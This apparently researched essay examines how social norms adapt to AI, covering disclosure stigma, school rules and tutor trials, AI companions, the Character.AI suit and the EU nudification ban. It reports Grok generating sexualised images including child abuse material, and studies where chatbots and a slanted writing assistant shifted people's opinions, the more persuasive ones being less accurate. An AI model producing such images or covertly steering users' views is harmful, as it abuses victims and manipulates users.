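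Disapproval of AI use may not fade simply because more people adopt it. People who adopt AI by choice may be the ones who never minded it, and later adopters could still disapprove. Thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, summarised by Butler and colleagues, found that people who look favourably on technology penalise disclosure of AI use less, but still penalise it. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also not have noticed the AI label. At least some did, since they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the label, compared with seven of 236 on code without it.

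Atlassian's results suggest that workplace culture matters, since the laziness stigma almost disappeared among people whose workplaces celebrate AI. But those people were not randomly assigned to their workplaces, and both companies sell AI products. For now, norms probably differ between groups of workers. An engineer at Microsoft can mention using AI without risk, while a freelancer may have good reason not to. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) notes that freelancers depend on clients' reviews, and cites research in which people judge novices more harshly than established professionals for seeming to use AI.

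In a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults, 46% said they would hide their use of AI, while 54% said that others should disclose theirs, according to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*. The article calls this a contradiction, but the two figures add up to 100%, so the 54% who want disclosure could be the same people who would disclose their own use. In that case, the public is divided over disclosure rather than hypocritical.

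Employers have mostly left the question open. Only 40% of employees in the Melbourne survey said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and in August 2026 only 26% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. The law has gone further in the European Union, where since August chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Neither rule covers whether an accountant should mention that AI drafted an email.

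### From school bans to tutors

Schools changed their rules quickly. New York City's public school system blocked ChatGPT on its networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. China's government has since gone further and issued a plan directing schools to guide students in using AI, according to *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*.

In the Melbourne survey, 83% of students, most of them in higher education, used AI regularly in their studies, but only half said their institution had a policy on responsible use. Four in five said relying on AI had led them to put in less effort, and many said they couldn't finish their work without it. These are self-reports, and some students may have exaggerated their dependence, but people rarely invent admissions like these to look good.

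A student also belongs to two groups with different expectations. Classmates may assume everyone uses a chatbot for a first draft, while the lecturer assumes nobody should. A written rule determines what the university can punish, but not which group's disapproval the student cares about. Students who think everyone else is using AI may feel cheated if they follow the rule.

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 gave conflicting results, so evidence about learning hasn't settled what schools should allow. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils seldom used the AI tutor in Khan Academy, an online learning service, and gained about as little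 as pupils without one. At an American university, Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The trials differed in age group, country, software and supervision, so they don't show that AI tutoring works for children and harms adults. The teacher's role plausibly matters, since pupils have less chance to let the AI do the exercise when a teacher runs the session. If so, a norm about when to use AI may be more useful than one about whether to use it, but much harder to state as a simple classroom rule.

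### Companions for adults and for children

AI companionship is already fairly common, though how common depends on the definition. In May 2026, 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including chatting for amusement, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Of these users, 31% (about 8% of all adults) call their chatbot a friend and another 15% call the relationship "more complicated", according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. The figure is lower for emotional support alone, which one in ten adults used chatbots for in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

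The median forecast from LEAP's experts in Murphy and colleagues is that 15% of American adults will use AI for companionship every day by 2030, about two and a half times the 2025 level, and that 30% will by 2040. The 27% in the May survey isn't comparable with these forecasts, because it also counts people who use AI this way only occasionally.

Many of the same experts think this will be bad for people. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters expected people to get worse at it. Experts were much more hopeful about other abilities, and 73% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, so their prediction about relationships doesn't just reflect general pessimism about AI.

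Yet someone who expects AI companions to weaken relationships in general might not disapprove of a friend who has one, and might even be glad that a lonely uncle does. Most people talk to chatbots in private, so they learn little about how many others do it or would mind. Like the Saudi husbands, they may misjudge what their neighbours think. A norm that seems strong could therefore turn out to be weak once people talk about it, or the reverse.

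Lawsuits over children's use of AI have moved faster than public opinion as measured in surveys. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Other families also sued. In November 2025, 13 months after the first suit, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. No law required this age limit, which is two years higher than Australia's for social media. The company acted out of fear of liability, which also slows the adoption of AI in hospitals.

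### Eleven months from outcry to ban

The fastest AI law so far concerns "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social media platform X, gained an image-editing feature. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of abuse to 31 December and cites an estimate that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

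X restricted the feature on 8 January. A spokesman for the European Commission called the output "illegal" and "appalling" (NDTV Profit, *'No Place In Europe'*), and on 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation (WSOC-TV, *European Union opens investigation into Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*). The Commission wasn't convinced at first that Europe needed a new ban. The commissioner responsible thought that existing laws already addressed part of the problem (Agence Europe, *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*).

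Members of the European Parliament disagreed. In March they voted 569 to 45 for a wider package that included a ban on AI "nudification" apps (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators from the Parliament and the member states reached agreement on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026), and the Parliament gave its final approval in June. Companies had until 2 December to comply. From that day, nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). General image tools stay legal if they have adequate safeguards (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

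Lawmakers could add the ban to a bill already in progress because the Commission happened to have proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, six weeks before the scandal. The AI Act itself had taken about three years from proposal to adoption, and a separate law on nudification would probably also have taken longer than 11 months.

The ban is also a poor example of a new norm, because it applied an old norm to a new tool, much as theatre audiences applied their rule about noise to mobile phones. Almost everyone already agreed that it is wrong to circulate naked pictures of people without their consent, or to make sexual images of children. An outcry would be harder to turn into a law where people disagree, as they do about disclosing AI use at work.

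Applying the ban will take longer than passing it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that on the first day, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular undressing websites. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed the regulators to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

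### Will AI outrun norms?

Many people worry that AI will advance too fast for society to adapt. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows nearly 400-fold in five years. Generational replacement moves average opinion by only three or four points in that time, even with a 40-point gap between the generations. By this argument, people will spend years living with AI systems that their norms don't fit.

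The argument compares norms with what AI can do in a laboratory, but most people don't need a norm for that. It is better to compare norms with use. Use of AI at work in the United States rose by 32 points in about three years, or more than ten points a year, which is over ten times as fast as generational replacement. The argument therefore still holds, although the gap is much smaller than the growth in task length suggests.

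But norms can change before a new generation grows up, because adults may have no settled view of something new and can form one quickly. Most Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation within two weeks of the first IVF birth, and a large majority of voters wanted to slow AI down within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Kiley and Vaisey found that people rarely change their minds for good, but that finding comes mostly from questions people had had years to think about.

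That is a good objection to the claim that norms always take decades. It is less reassuring about the gap, because Americans quickly came to disapprove of AI, and their disapproval has lasted while their use of it more than doubled. An opinion formed quickly can be as hard to change as an old one. Their disapproval was also of AI in general. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast still has to decide whether to trust a colleague who used it, and people's judgements on such questions differ between workplaces.

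Institutions can also set rules before norms form. New York's schools had a rule on ChatGPT within weeks of its release, Character.AI raised its age limit without a law requiring it, and the EU banned nudification apps within a year. A rule can help people coordinate. At a company like Microsoft, management's enthusiasm for AI may also have done much to remove the stigma around using it.

But rules cover only part of what people do with AI. Most employees in the Melbourne survey had no workplace policy, about half of all employees admitted using AI in ways that broke workplace rules, and 63% had seen colleagues use it inappropriately. The last figure matters most for norms, because a worker who sees others ignore a policy learns that people don't expect anyone to follow it. The Australian teenagers who kept their social media accounts seem to have learned the same. Early rules work best when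 they back up something most people already believe, as with nudification.

AI might also close the gap by changing people's opinions itself, and experiments show that it can. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that chatbots changed political opinions most when they supplied many factual claims. They also found that the more persuasive versions were less accurate.

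AI can influence people's opinions even when they aren't using it to debate. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as did their answers in a survey afterwards. A company whose assistant drafts millions of emails could have a similar effect on how people feel about AI, whether or not it intends to.

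Opinion polls so far show no sign that ordinary use makes people more accepting of AI. Approval has not risen even though tens of millions of Americans have started to use it. In the persuasion experiments, researchers set the AI up to promote a view on one topic and mostly measured the effect soon afterwards, whereas the typical user asks for a recipe or a summary. Future assistants could be more persuasive, or their makers could give them a view to promote. Even then, each conversation would change one person's mind in private. A worker convinced by a chatbot that there is nothing wrong with using AI would still not know what colleagues thought, and might keep hiding that they use it.
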